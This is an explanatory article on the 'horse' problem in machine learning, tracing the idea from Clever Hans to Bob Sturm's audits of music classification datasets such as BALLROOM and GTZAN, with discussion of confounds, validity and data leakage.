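# The "horse" problem: systems that give the right answers without solving the intended problem

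## What a "horse" is and where the idea comes from

In machine learning, a "horse" is a system that appears to solve a problem but relies on characteristics irrelevant to it. Bob Sturm, a researcher in music information retrieval (the field that builds software to extract information such as genre or tempo from recordings), defined the term in 2014. He took the name from Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to small movements of the people questioning it.

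Researchers usually judge a system by giving it inputs whose answers they already know and counting how many it gets right. A horse can score very highly on such a test. The count is accurate, and repeating the test will give much the same result, but the horse lacks the ability that people infer from its score.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching Hans with school methods, including a counting frame, and rewarded him with bread and carrots. By 1904 he was showing the horse daily, free of charge, in a courtyard in northern Berlin. Hans answered mainly by tapping his right forefoot, and nodded or shook his head for yes and no. Oskar Pfungst described the repertoire in *Clever Hans* (1911). Asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, Hans tapped nine times and then ten. For the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He also seemed to read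 German, spell words using a numbered table of letters, tell the time and name musical notes.

Observers had reasons to take Hans's apparent intelligence seriously. He answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made deliberate signalling by his owner an unlikely explanation. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, among them the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. The group had ruled out intentional signals and the kinds of unintentional signals that animal trainers already used, but not an unintentional signal that nobody yet knew about. Many people still concluded that it had certified the horse's intelligence, a misreading that Stumpf corrected in his introduction to Pfungst's book.

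### How Pfungst found the cue

Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, conducted the detailed experiments in October and November 1904. He ran the same tasks both when the questioner knew the correct answer and when he did not. To test addition, for example, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. They then repeated the problem knowing the sum.

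| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a word on a placard | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst reported that Hans answered 90 to 100% of questions correctly overall when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% when the questioner didn't. He attributed the successes in the second group to chance. Hans scored higher in a few small series of that kind. In one, he gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but Pfungst traced those four answers to the horse's keeper, who knew them and was standing nearby.

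The horse's supporters already explained such failures by saying that Hans noticed when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for him. Pfungst therefore had to establish what the horse was responding to. He fitted large blinders and sorted the trials by whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had misled people. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge, and 72% of his answers in those trials were correct. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made sight appear unnecessary.

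Pfungst then discovered the signal by watching von Osten. After posing a problem, a questioner would bend forward very slightly, and Hans would begin to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head would jerk up slightly, and Hans would stop. Both of the questioner's movements were involuntary. In most stopwatch measurements, the jerk came before the horse's reaction, but the results were much less clear for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest.

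Pfungst removed the doubt by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. Hans would even start tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note without having asked a question. This experiment is stronger evidence than the earlier ones because it showed that this particular cue was enough to produce an answer, right or wrong. The comparison of known and unknown answers had shown that Hans could not calculate unaided, and the blinders had shown that he needed to see the questioner.

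### Sturm's definition

Sturm (2014), in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, applied the approach to software, using two experiments similar to the ones on Hans. He repeated the article's definition in *On horses in MIR* (2014), a message to participants at ISMIR, the field's annual conference. He defined a horse as a system that appears capable of a remarkable human feat, such as recognising the genre of a piece of music, but is "actually working by using irrelevant characteristics (confounds)".

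Sturm added that the word is "not meant to be an aspersion". It describes how a system relates to a particular problem, and whether a horse is useful depends on what its users need. Hans was a horse in Sturm's sense only with respect to arithmetic. He was very good at spotting movements, and reacted within about a third of a second to ones that experienced observers had missed for months.

### How developers train and score a classifier

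Most of the systems in this debate are classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed list of categories. To build one that separates disco from blues, a developer normally collects recordings, labels each one, and uses a training procedure to find rules that reproduce the labels, rather than writing the rules by hand. Many classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. To train one, the procedure feeds in a recording, compares the output with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the output closer to the label, and repeats this many times. Nothing in the procedure refers to music, so the rules it finds can rely on any property of the recordings that helps to match the labels.

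A network could also do well by memorising its training examples. To guard against this, developers first divide the labelled recordings into training and testing sets, a split called a partition. In *The "Horse" Inside*, for example, Sturm (2016) trained a system on 492 recordings of ballroom dance music and tested it on another 206.

Suppose that a radio archive wants software to tell flamenco from fado, a Portuguese style of song. A librarian has labelled 200 of its 300 recordings flamenco and the other 100 fado. These labels are the *ground truth*, the answers against which the developers compare the system's outputs. Despite the name, some labels may be wrong, since librarians make mistakes. The developers train the system on 240 recordings and test it on the other 60, of which 40 are flamenco and 20 are fado. The system gets all 40 flamenco recordings and 16 of the 20 fado recordings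 right.

A *figure of merit* is any number that summarises this agreement. One is accuracy, here 56 out of 60, or 93%. Another is normalised accuracy, the average of the success rates for each label, here (100% + 80%) / 2 = 90%. Normalised accuracy is more informative when some labels are more common than others. A program that always answered "flamenco" would have an accuracy of 67% but a normalised accuracy of only 50%.

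Now suppose that the archive recorded all its flamenco in one studio, where bad wiring left a faint hum on the tapes, and that few of the fado tapes have the hum. The hum is a *confound*: it varies with the label, so the test cannot separate its effect from that of the music. If the system answers "flamenco" whenever it detects the hum, the hum is also its *cue*, the property of the input it uses to choose an answer. A confound is present in the dataset even if no system uses it as a cue. Four fado tapes with the hum would explain the system's four mistakes. If an engineer filtered the hum out of all 60 test recordings, the system would answer "fado" every time and its normalised accuracy would drop to 50%, although a listener could still hear the flamenco.

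### From "better than chance" to "has learned the concept"

The archive's developers can, for practical purposes, rule out luck as the explanation for 56 correct answers out of 60, because someone who tossed a coin for each recording would do at least this well about once in two trillion attempts. But they would be mistaken to conclude that the system must therefore have learned to recognise flamenco.

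Sturm finds this reasoning in prominent work. In one of the field's most cited papers, Tzanetakis and Cook (2002) tested genre classifiers on what became the most used public dataset for the task. The classifiers did better than random choice, so Tzanetakis and Cook concluded that their features, the numerical descriptions of sound that a classifier receives, provide information about genre "and therefore musical content in general". Tsunoo and colleagues argued in 2009 that their features contained enough information for genre classification because accuracy was significantly above random baselines.

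Sturm objects that such conclusions allow for only two explanations, luck and "musical intelligence", whereas Hans's answers came from neither luck nor arithmetic. A result favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first than under the second. A score of 56 out of 60 is extremely unlikely if the system is guessing, so it is strong evidence against guessing. But a hum detector is about as likely to get that score as a good flamenco recogniser, so the score does not help distinguish between them. A larger test with the same confound would make luck even less credible, but it still would not show whether the system relies on the hum.

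A score well above chance shows that the features carry information about the labels in that dataset. It does not show that the system has learned the musical concepts those labels name, and Sturm traces the unsupported inference partly to an assumption about teaching. Von Osten believed that he had taught Hans the inner meaning of numbers, but making a horse tap its hoof twice, over and over, does not clearly teach it what 2 means. Likewise, pushing a network's outputs towards the label "waltz" does not clearly teach it to recognise a waltz. Sturm accepts that a high-scoring system may not be a horse, but holds that its ability remains undemonstrated until somebody runs an experiment that could tell the difference.

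### How the term spread, and its relatives

The word confused many people when Sturm first used it in a talk at ISMIR in October 2014, so he proposed a discussion session to explain it. Julián Urbano, another researcher in the field, supported the idea. Thibault Langlois replied that a horse is much the same as what a widely discussed medical paper called a "false positive". The comparison is only partly right, because a false positive that arises by chance tends to disappear when the experiment is repeated, while a horse keeps its score as long as the cue is present. Langlois also suggested training on a very large collection and testing on a separate one. That would expose some horses, but only if the two collections do not share the confound. For example, testing on a second archive with flamenco from the same humming studio would not expose a system that relies on the hum.

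Two years later Sturm organised a workshop at Queen Mary University of London, where he then worked. The announcement, QMUL's *HORSE 2016* (2016), asked researchers whether they had uncovered a horse in their own field, or a "Potemkin village", an impressive façade with little behind it. According to Sturm's account, reproduced in Nuit Blanche's *Sunday Morning Videos* (2016), ten speakers addressed an audience of about 60, including people from industry and government. In a later lecture, *On horses in machine learning* (2020), Sturm applied the term to machine learning in general.

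The problem is also called the "Clever Hans effect", a phrase machine-learning researchers borrowed from psychology, where it refers to results produced by an experimenter's unintended signals. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, list it among several earlier names for what they call shortcut learning. They also describe a similar case in which rats seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

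In their software example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on pictures of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fitted the original pictures: shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test on similar pictures could not show which rule the network had learned.

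The terms "horse" and "shortcut" overlap, but their definitions differ. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests and fails under more challenging conditions. Sturm's definition of a horse depends on whether the characteristics a system uses are relevant to the problem. A system that relied on an irrelevant cue would still be a horse if that cue accompanied the label in every recording it ever received, but nobody would observe the failure that marks a shortcut. Under either definition, someone has to say what the right solution would have been. Geirhos and colleagues accept that this is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the property that mattered.

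## Stating the intended problem before measuring

Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on the problem the system is meant to solve. A hum detector is nearly sufficient if the radio archive only wants to sort tapes from its own studio, but the hum is irrelevant if the archive wants software that recognises flamenco wherever it was recorded. Judging a system therefore starts with stating the *intended problem*, which is what the people who set the task want solved, as opposed to what earns a high score.

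Researchers often don't state the intended problem before measuring. They collect labelled recordings and treat the labels as the definition of the problem, so solving it means matching as many labels as possible. In *Formalizing the Problem of Music Description*, Sturm, Bardeli and colleagues (2014) connect the lack of a definition with the apparent paradox that a system can match the labels of a music dataset without taking the music into account. They respond by listing what a researcher must specify before anyone can say whether a system works.

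### The parts of a use case

Their account separates music from recordings of it. A person can point to a score of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony but not to the symphony itself, and software only ever receives recordings. In slightly simplified notation, a system is a map

S : R → D

where R is the set of recordings that the system must handle and D is the set of descriptions that it may give. The map usually has two stages: a feature extractor turns a recording into numbers, and a classifier turns the numbers into a description.

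A *use case* specifies the music, the recordings, the permitted descriptions and the success criteria. In an example from Sturm and colleagues, the music consists of performances by the accordionist Buckwheat Zydeco, movements of Vivaldi's "The Four Seasons", and traditional Beijing opera. The recordings are all possible 30-second digital excerpts. The vocabulary has two words, "Blues" and "Classical", and a rule allows at most one per recording, so a system can output either word or nothing.

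Even with all that settled, success could mean different things. One criterion requires "Blues" for all the zydeco, "Classical" for all the Vivaldi and no label for the opera. Another requires that every zydeco and Vivaldi recording get some label, and that the probability of an opera recording getting one be below 0.1. A system that labeled all the Vivaldi "Blues" and all the zydeco "Classical" could meet the second criterion but would fail the first.

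Success criteria can also cover how a system reaches its answers. A use case might require that a tempo estimate depend on how often notes begin, or that an answer arrive within 100 milliseconds. Requirements about what an answer depends on matter most for detecting horses. If the only criterion is agreement with the labels, any cue that produces agreement is acceptable, so no system that meets the criterion would count as a horse.

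A labelled dataset cannot replace a use case. It is a sample of recordings paired with descriptions, and it includes no success criteria. It also does not specify which other recordings the system should handle, so nobody can tell how well the sample represents them.

Sturm later applied the scheme to Shazam, an app that identifies a song from a short snippet. The music is limited to what is in the specific recordings in Shazam's database, and the inputs are all 10-second recordings of that music. The descriptions give the artist, title, album and similar data. Success might mean naming the right song in a noisy room, or increasing music sales. Shazam reduces a snippet to a pattern of points in time and frequency and looks for the same pattern in its database. This has little in common with how people follow music, but the pattern is relevant to identifying a particular recording, which is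 all the use case requires.

Published systems vary widely in how well their developers defined the task. Sturm and colleagues praise a 1997 system by Roger Dannenberg and others, which let a computer accompanist recognise a musician's playing style, such as "lyrical", "frantic" or "syncopated". Dannenberg's group required only that one particular performer could produce these styles at will and that the computer could tell them apart within five seconds. It did not try to define the styles themselves. The group then tried the system in a live performance, found that the laboratory scores had been too optimistic, and reduced the false alarms by adjusting a confidence threshold.

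Their contrasting example is a 2008 system by Douglas Turnbull and others, which described each song with ten words from a vocabulary of 174. Turnbull's group wanted "sensible" descriptions but never said what that meant. They measured how well the system's words agreed with labels that people had given the songs. When a song had more or fewer than ten labels, they removed some at random or added random words until it had ten. A system could therefore lose points for leaving out a word that nobody had applied to the song.

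### Four ways to label the same dances

The BALLROOM dataset shows what happens when a task is less clear than it looks. Dixon, Gouyon and Widmer (2004), in *Towards Characterisation of Music via Rhythmic Patterns*, collected 698 excerpts of about 30 seconds each from a website for ballroom dancers. The website sorted them into eight dances: cha cha, jive, quickstep, rumba, samba, tango, waltz and Viennese waltz. The researchers wanted to test whether rhythmic patterns indicate genre. For instance, a bar of cha cha and a bar of rumba can each contain three quarter notes and two eighth notes, but in a different order.

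Dixon and colleagues extracted the typical rise and fall of loudness over one bar of each excerpt, and gave every bar the same number of measurement points so that the pattern would contain no information about tempo. Classifiers that used only these patterns had an accuracy of up to 50%, compared with 16% for always guessing the most common dance. Adding tempo and other features raised accuracy to 96%.

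Much of that accuracy could be achieved without any rhythmic pattern. In *Evaluating rhythmic descriptors for musical genre classification*, Gouyon, Dixon and colleagues (2004) gave each excerpt the label of the training excerpt with the closest tempo (nearest-neighbour classification). Using only the tempo listed on the website, this method was right 82.3% of the time. A short list of thresholds did almost as well, at 78.6%: below 91 beats per minute meant waltz, 124 to 141 meant tango, above 180 meant quickstep, and so on. With tempos that software had estimated from the audio, nearest-neighbour accuracy fell to 51.7%, mainly because such software often reports half or twice the correct tempo.

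Tempo follows the label so closely because the World DanceSport Federation sets a narrow tempo range for each dance in competition. Sturm argues that these rules are meant to balance skill and difficulty, and are not based on surveys of how musicians play these styles. Some excerpts fall outside these ranges, but most of the music on the website was close to the official tempos.

Sturm built his own tempo-only classifier, again with nearest neighbours, after merging the two kinds of waltz into one label. It did well but confused dances with similar tempos. He then halved or doubled the listed tempos of some dances and ran it again. The official ranges make it clear why this helped:

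| Dance | Official tempo (beats per minute) | Sturm's factor | Adjusted tempo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samba | 100–104 | 0.5 | 50–52 |
| Jive | 168–176 | 0.5 | 84–88 |
| Quickstep | 200–208 | 0.5 | 100–104 |
| Tango | 124–132 | 1 | 124–132 |
| Waltz | 84–90 | 2 | 168–180 |
| Viennese waltz | 174–180 | 1 | 174–180 |
| Rumba | 100–108 | 2 | 200–216 |
| Cha cha | 120–128 | 2 | 240–256 |

Before the adjustment, samba falls inside the range for rumba, and cha cha overlaps with tango. Afterwards, the only overlap is between the two waltzes, which share a label. The adjusted classifier matched about as many labels as the neural network Sturm was investigating.

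The factor used in this second result depends on the dance, so nobody could apply it to a recording without already knowing the answer. The result shows how well a system could do using tempo if it had some other way to choose between a tempo and its half or double. The classifier matches most of the labels even without this adjustment, which shows that a system can do so without any information about rhythmic patterns.

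Sturm identified two more ways a system could get the labels right. He listened to the excerpts and found that the bandoneon, a kind of concertina, occurs only in the tangos, and that whistles, the pandeiro (a hand drum) and the cuica (a friction drum) occur only in the sambas. Other dances have typical combinations of instruments, so a system could do well by recognising instruments, although Sturm did not build one to test this. The second way has no clear connection with anything a listener would notice. He took a curve that describes how strongly the sound repeats itself at different time intervals, and calculated its mean, its variance and how often it crosses the value 0.5. A nearest-neighbour classifier using only these three numbers was right more than 70% of the time.

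No one can tell from a BALLROOM score which of these routes a system takes. Whether the route matters depends on the use case, and researchers have described the task differently. In 2008, for example, Thomas Lidy and Andreas Rauber described it as classifying pieces into a given list of genres, and instruments would be a good guide for that. Sturm holds that the original task was to learn repetitive rhythmic patterns. In his view, anyone who defends a tempo detector on the grounds that tempo matters in ballroom dancing is changing the task after the fact.

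The early papers give that defence more support than Sturm allows. Dixon and colleagues did propose a hypothesis about rhythmic patterns, but they tested it by classifying dances, and they called tempo one of the most important features for that task. *Dance Music Classification* (Gouyon and Dixon, 2004) describes a system that first estimates the tempo, then chooses among specialised classifiers for the two or three dances that usually have that tempo. Its accuracy was 67.6%, or 82.1% when it was given the correct tempo. This design is sensible for someone who wants music for a competition, but of little use to someone looking for tango rhythms at any speed. The dataset's creators had both uses in mind from the start, and the labels do not distinguish between them.

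### How a system that solves the problem can lose

A scoring rule that rewards something other than solving the intended problem can also penalise a system that makes real progress. Sturm imagines a system that has learned to recognise the rhythm of a waltz but cannot handle music outside triple metre (three beats to the bar). Only the waltzes in BALLROOM are in triple metre, so the system labels every waltz correctly, for the right reason, and guesses at random among the other six labels for everything else.

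Its success rate is 1 for waltz and 1/6 for each of the other six dances. Its normalised accuracy is

(1 + 6 × 1/6) / 7 = 2/7

or a little over 28.5%. Random guessing among all seven labels would get 1/7, about 14.3%. Plain accuracy is somewhat kinder to the system, because waltzes are common. Sturm's test set has 52 waltzes and 154 other recordings, so the system should get about 78 of the 206 right, or 38%. Either way, it looks hopeless next to the classifier that used three meaningless statistics and was right more than 70% of the time. A developer who chose between them by score would discard the only one that recognises any rhythm.

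In a less extreme published case, the tempo-free rhythmic patterns of Dixon and colleagues came closest to their stated hypothesis but scored 50%, where tempo alone scored over 80%. Some of the shortfall came from real weaknesses, such as the software's poor extraction of patterns from music with little percussion. But some of the apparent mistakes were reasonable as judgements about rhythm. The classifier got only 23 of the 65 Viennese waltzes right and called 30 of them plain waltzes. The two dances have the same metre and often the same rhythmic patterns, and the clearest difference between them is tempo, which the researchers had deliberately removed.

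A low score is no better evidence than a high one of whether a system solves the intended problem, unless someone has shown that the test measures this.

### What an accuracy test can support

Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, use BALLROOM to work out which conclusions such a test allows. They define validity as the truth of an inference from evidence, so it is a property of conclusions, and the same experiment can support one conclusion but not another. They take four types of validity from a 2002 textbook by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell and apply them to an ordinary experiment. They trained seven simple classifiers on 488 of the recordings and tested them on the other 210. For each recording, the classifiers received 13 numbers describing the timing of its notes. The classifiers were right 66 to 72% of the time, while strategies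 that ignored the audio were right no more than 16% of the time.

*Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether two things really vary together. Scores this far above chance are strong evidence of a link between the features and the labels, but they don't show which classifier is best. Sturm and Flexer repeated the experiment with 1,000 different random partitions. The best classifier of one family beat the best of the other in only about 60% of them, so a ranking based on a single partition could easily have been reversed.

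*Internal validity* concerns claims about causes. Tempo is a confound in BALLROOM, so the score alone cannot show that the classifiers answered correctly because they recognised rhythm. Sturm and Flexer tested this with an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one factor to see its effect. They sped up or slowed down the test recordings without altering the pitch, which preserved the rhythmic patterns. The accuracy of all seven classifiers dropped, so they had been relying at least partly on tempo.

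*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An inflatable cuff measures blood pressure indirectly, but doctors can trust it because they understand the physics connecting cuff pressure with arterial pressure. Nobody has a comparable account connecting accuracy on BALLROOM with the recognition of rhythm. According to Sturm and Flexer, a label such as "Waltz" can stand for a rhythm, a type of dance or a tempo rule. A different figure of merit or a better statistical test does not help, because neither separates the three meanings. The experimenter has to change the experiment so that only recognising rhythm leads to the right answer.

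*External validity* concerns whether a causal finding holds under other conditions. Other researchers had returned to the same website about a decade later and collected 3,484 more excerpts of the same eight dances. The classifiers trained on the old recordings were right 62 to 68% of the time on the new ones, only slightly worse than before. What they had learned carried over to the new excerpts, but this doesn't prove that it was general. The site still catered for the same kind of dancer, and Sturm and Flexer suspect that the new excerpts have the same tempo confound.

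A plain accuracy test supports a statistical conclusion and little else. According to Sturm and Flexer, the most one can conclude from it is that "the system has learned something about this dataset".

Music datasets have grown enormously, and neural networks have replaced most hand-made features. Sturm and Flexer argue that a larger dataset or a different training method does not remove the problem, and that BALLROOM is still useful because researchers have examined its contents so thoroughly. The same questions arise for language models. *On the validity of employing ChatGPT for distant reading of music similarity* (2024) compared the chatbot's ratings of musical similarity with people's ratings. The correlation was moderate, and lower than the average agreement between two people. The study found construct validity to be the weakest point, because it is nearly impossible to establish what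 the chatbot's ratings measure.

### A problem with known rules

Part of the difficulty with BALLROOM is that nobody can write down what makes a piece of music a rumba. Sturm and Collins (2014), in *The Kiki-Bouba Challenge*, avoided this by inventing two kinds of music, Kiki and Bouba, named after a spiky shape and a rounded one that psychologists use to study how people associate shapes with words. Computer programs compose the music, and because the programs are public, anyone can look up the rules and generate as many recordings as they like. The labels are correct by construction, and no copyright prevents researchers from sharing the data.

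A piece of Kiki alternates between accelerating build-ups and chaotic "freak-outs", with bright, percussive sounds and almost no echo. Bouba resembles a slow funeral chorale, with a small set of chords, soft attacks and a great deal of echo. Sturm and Collins set four tasks:

- Given unlabelled recordings, discover that there are two kinds of music and what distinguishes them.
- Given labelled examples, identify a new recording as Kiki, Bouba or neither.
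- Find real music that resembles one or the other, such as a jazz funeral march for Bouba.
- Compose new pieces of each kind by rules that a musician would find meaningful.

In every case the system must work from musical content such as rhythm, harmony and form. BALLROOM lacks a success criterion of this kind.

Sturm and Collins then showed that a system can easily meet the usual standard without meeting theirs. They counted how often the sound wave crossed zero in successive slices of about 46 milliseconds, and computed the mean and variance of the counts over longer stretches. Using these two numbers, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on 250 recordings of each kind labelled all 500 test recordings correctly. They reject the classifier as a solution because people don't hear or describe music in terms of zero crossings. It also cannot answer "neither", so it would have to call a twelve-bar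 blues either Kiki or Bouba.

Stating the rules therefore defines what would count as a solution, but it does not make accuracy a better test of whether a system has found one. Kiki and Bouba differ in tempo, tuning, loudness, echo and several other ways, and any one of these might be enough to tell them apart. Sturm and Collins could dismiss their own classifier because they had chosen its features and knew what it measured. They would have found it much harder to dismiss a neural network that got the same perfect score from the raw audio.

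They also anticipate the objection that little can be learned about real music from invented music. They concede that a finished Kiki-Bouba classifier would probably be useless for telling real genres apart. The benefit would come from developing methods that respond to musical content, and they see no reason to expect methods that fail on two artificial genres to succeed on real ones. That is a fair argument for starting with an easy case, but it leaves open whether success would transfer to real music. In 2014 they knew of no acceptable solution to any of the four tasks.

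The ability to make hybrids may be the most useful feature of generated music, though "The Kiki-Bouba Challenge" mentions it only as a way to make the challenge harder. Its code can already produce hybrids called Bouki and Kiba. An experimenter could use the same approach to give Bouba's slow chorale the dry sound of Kiki, change nothing else, and see whether the system's answer depends on the harmony or the echo.

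## Searching the test data for cues that give the answer away

Once the intended problem is clear, the next step is to search the dataset for anything else that varies with the labels. This doesn't require access to any system, so a single audit can benefit everyone who uses the dataset. Bob Sturm's work on GTZAN, the dataset on which Tzanetakis and Cook tested their genre classifiers in 2002, shows how to do such an audit. GTZAN contains 1,000 excerpts of about 30 seconds, 100 for each of ten labels: blues, classical, country, disco, hip hop, jazz, metal, pop, reggae and rock.

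*The State of the Art Ten Years After* (Sturm, 2014) counted about 100 published studies that had used GTZAN by 2012. In 96 of them, researchers compared a system's answers with the labels, and 49 used no other dataset. Only five studies by people other than Sturm gave any sign that someone had listened to the excerpts. One of these reported that the labels seemed right and that no artist seemed to appear twice. Nobody could easily check these claims, because GTZAN came without titles or artists' names.

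### Identifying the recordings

Sturm first had to identify the recordings. A commercial service compared each excerpt's audio fingerprint, the kind of pattern Shazam uses, with those of more than 30 million songs. It recognised 606 excerpts, but got four of them wrong. One was Metallica playing the "Imperial March" from Star Wars, which it labelled as a track from a CD meant to improve sleep.

He then identified another 313 excerpts by hand, which left 81 unknown. His methods were recognising the music, searching for lyrics online, checking album track lists and asking friends (Sturm, 2012, *An Analysis of the GTZAN Music Genre Dataset*).

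He also used fingerprints to find repetitions within the dataset. He compared every pair of excerpts, almost 500,000 pairs, and listened to those with many matching points. This method finds copies of the same passage but misses different passages from one recording, so he also looked for repeated titles in his new list of artists and songs, and listened to confirm.

| What the audit looked for | Main method | Result |
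|---|---|---|
| Exact repetitions | Fingerprints | 50 |
| Other repeats of a recording | List of artists and titles | 21 suspected |
| Different versions of a song | List of artists and titles | 13 |
| Number of artists | List of artists and titles | 248 to 329 |
| Possible wrong labels | Listeners' tags | 52 |

The same excerpt of Queen's "Tie Your Mother Down" appears twice, once labeled rock and once labeled metal, so a system that gives both copies the same answer must get at least one wrong.

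The number of artists could be anywhere from 248, if the 81 unknown excerpts all came from artists already on the list, to 329, if each came from a different artist who appears nowhere else in the dataset. Either way, some labels depend on very few artists. All 100 blues excerpts come from nine artists, 35 of the reggae excerpts are by Bob Marley, and 24 of the pop excerpts are by Britney Spears. A system that learned to recognise Marley's voice could label more than a third of the reggae excerpts correctly without learning anything else about reggae.

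### Checking the labels

To look for wrong labels in GTZAN, Sturm needed an independent description of the music, so he used tags from last.fm, a website where listeners attach words such as "zydeco" or "female vocalists" to songs and artists. Each tag has a count from 0 to 100, which reflects the share of people tagging the song who chose it.

For each GTZAN label, he collected the tags that had a count above 50 on at least 5% of the identified excerpts. The tags for blues included "cajun" and "zydeco", because the dataset's blues artists include zydeco musicians. He then treated each excerpt's tag counts as votes for the labels they matched. He flagged an excerpt if none of its tags matched its own label, or if another label got at least as many votes. For instance, "Johnnie Can't Dance" by Wayne Toups & Zydecajun is labeled country, but it got 16 votes for country and 150 for blues, with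 100 from "zydeco" and 50 from "cajun".

The rule flagged 74 excerpts. He attributed 22 of these to missing or unreliable tags and kept the other 52 as possible mislabelings. The number of mislabelings is much less certain than the number of exact repetitions, which was 50 in all three versions of the audit. The 2012 version used musicological criteria as well as tags and listed 108 wrong or debatable labels. *The GTZAN dataset* (Sturm, 2013) used a different formula for comparing tags and listed 59.

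He also listened to the whole dataset and found distortion in several excerpts. The last 25 seconds of one reggae excerpt are useless.

### What a "perfect" system should score

We can use the 52 disputed labels to estimate roughly how well a system could score on GTZAN if it really recognised the music. In the worst case, a system that always chose the label that best fits the listeners' tags would be marked wrong on all 52 disputed excerpts. If the other 948 labels are correct, including those of the 81 unidentified excerpts, its accuracy would then be 94.8%.

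A system that scores higher must match GTZAN's labels on some of the disputed excerpts. This could be legitimate, since some of them fit two labels equally well. But the system might also have learned the dataset's peculiarities. In GTZAN, 12 excerpts by the New Bomb Turks are labelled metal, although last.fm listeners mostly call the band punk. A system that recognised the band from its training examples would match the label, but would be no better at recognising metal.

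A score above 94.8% is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof of an error. Sturm examined six published results near this line and concluded that none of them was sound:

- Three came from the same mistake in an experimental procedure, which he found with the help of the researchers involved.
- One came from a group that had accidentally tested its system on the training data.
- One could not have come from the proper operation of the system described.
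- One contradicted well-established principles, and he could not reproduce it.

*Music Classification*, a 2021 tutorial, notes that researchers can now quickly exceed 90% on GTZAN and sometimes reach 100%. It calls the perfect scores questionable because some of the labels are wrong.

### An experiment with 220 systems

To measure how much a fault affects scores, Sturm built systems with five methods. Three were simple baselines that shared the same features. One of these was nearest neighbour, and the other two summarise each label statistically and choose the closest summary. The remaining methods, SRCAM and MAPsCAT, used more elaborate features, and each had reached 83% accuracy in earlier tests on GTZAN.

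He divided the dataset into halves in four ways:

- at random, ten times over
- at random, ten times over, after removing 67 repeated and 2 distorted excerpts
- with an *artist filter*, which ensures that no artist appears in both halves
- with the same artist filter, after removing the repeated and distorted excerpts.

Each half served once for training and once for testing. This gave 20 + 20 + 2 + 2 = 44 systems for each method, or 220 in total.

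Removing the repetitions made little difference to four of the methods. Nearest neighbour's normalised accuracy fell from 63% to just under 60%. The artist filter had a much larger effect. The weakest baseline lost 7 points, SRCAM lost about 22 and MAPsCAT lost 25. Both of the elaborate methods fell below 56%.

In 2005, Michael Mandel and Dan Ellis found that scores were too high when songs from the same album appeared in both the training and the test data, and Elias Pampalk and colleagues found the same for songs by the same artist. Excerpts from one album usually share a singer, instruments, a studio and the engineer's processing. In GTZAN, any of these can lead a system to the right label.

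Applying the artist filter and removing the repetitions lowered SRCAM's F-score for blues by 62 points. This score combines the share of blues excerpts that SRCAM found with the share of its "blues" answers that were right.

The artist filter does not show which shared property a system used, and some of the drop in scores may not come from irrelevant cues. There are nine blues artists, with four in one half of the data and five in the other. Systems therefore train on a narrower range of blues than they would with random halves, and might do worse even if they had learned something relevant. Sturm reduced this problem by including both blues and zydeco in each half, but he used only one filtered partition. The experiment is strong evidence that the original scores were too high, but weaker evidence of what each system had learned.

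### Why a shared flaw does not cancel out

Reviewers objected that every system faced the same faults, so researchers could still compare the scores. Sturm set out to test this claim. It would be true if the faults raised every score by the same amount. For two systems, the difference between their reported scores is

(a₁ + g₁) − (a₂ + g₂) = (a₁ − a₂) + (g₁ − g₂)

where a is the score a system would get without the flaw and g is what it gains from the flaw. The gains cancel out only if g₁ = g₂.

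In the GTZAN experiment, MAPsCAT scored 25 points higher with random partitions than with the artist filter, while the weakest baseline scored only 7 points higher. So 18 points of the difference between them came from how the data was divided. With random partitions, MAPsCAT was significantly better than all three baselines, but with the artist filter it was not significantly different from two of them. A researcher who saw only the first result would have credited MAPsCAT's features with an advantage that mostly disappears when the test artists are absent from the training data. SRCAM was the best of the five systems with both ways of dividing the data.

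The gains differ because the methods use training examples differently. If the training data contains an exact copy of a test excerpt, nearest neighbour finds that copy at a distance of zero and takes its label. One copy barely affects a method that summarises 50 training excerpts.

A recent experiment on music generation found even larger differences. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond File-Level Splits*, trained models to predict the next notes of a piece and measured their prediction error on 100 test pieces. They replaced 3.29% of the training material either with other versions of the test pieces or with the same amount of unrelated music. The other versions reduced the error by different amounts:

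| Model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| MIDI-GPT | 30.2% |
| Large transformer | 27.1% |
| Medium transformer | 21.5% |
| Small transformer | 20.3% |
| LSTM | 4.7% |
| TCN | 4.0% |

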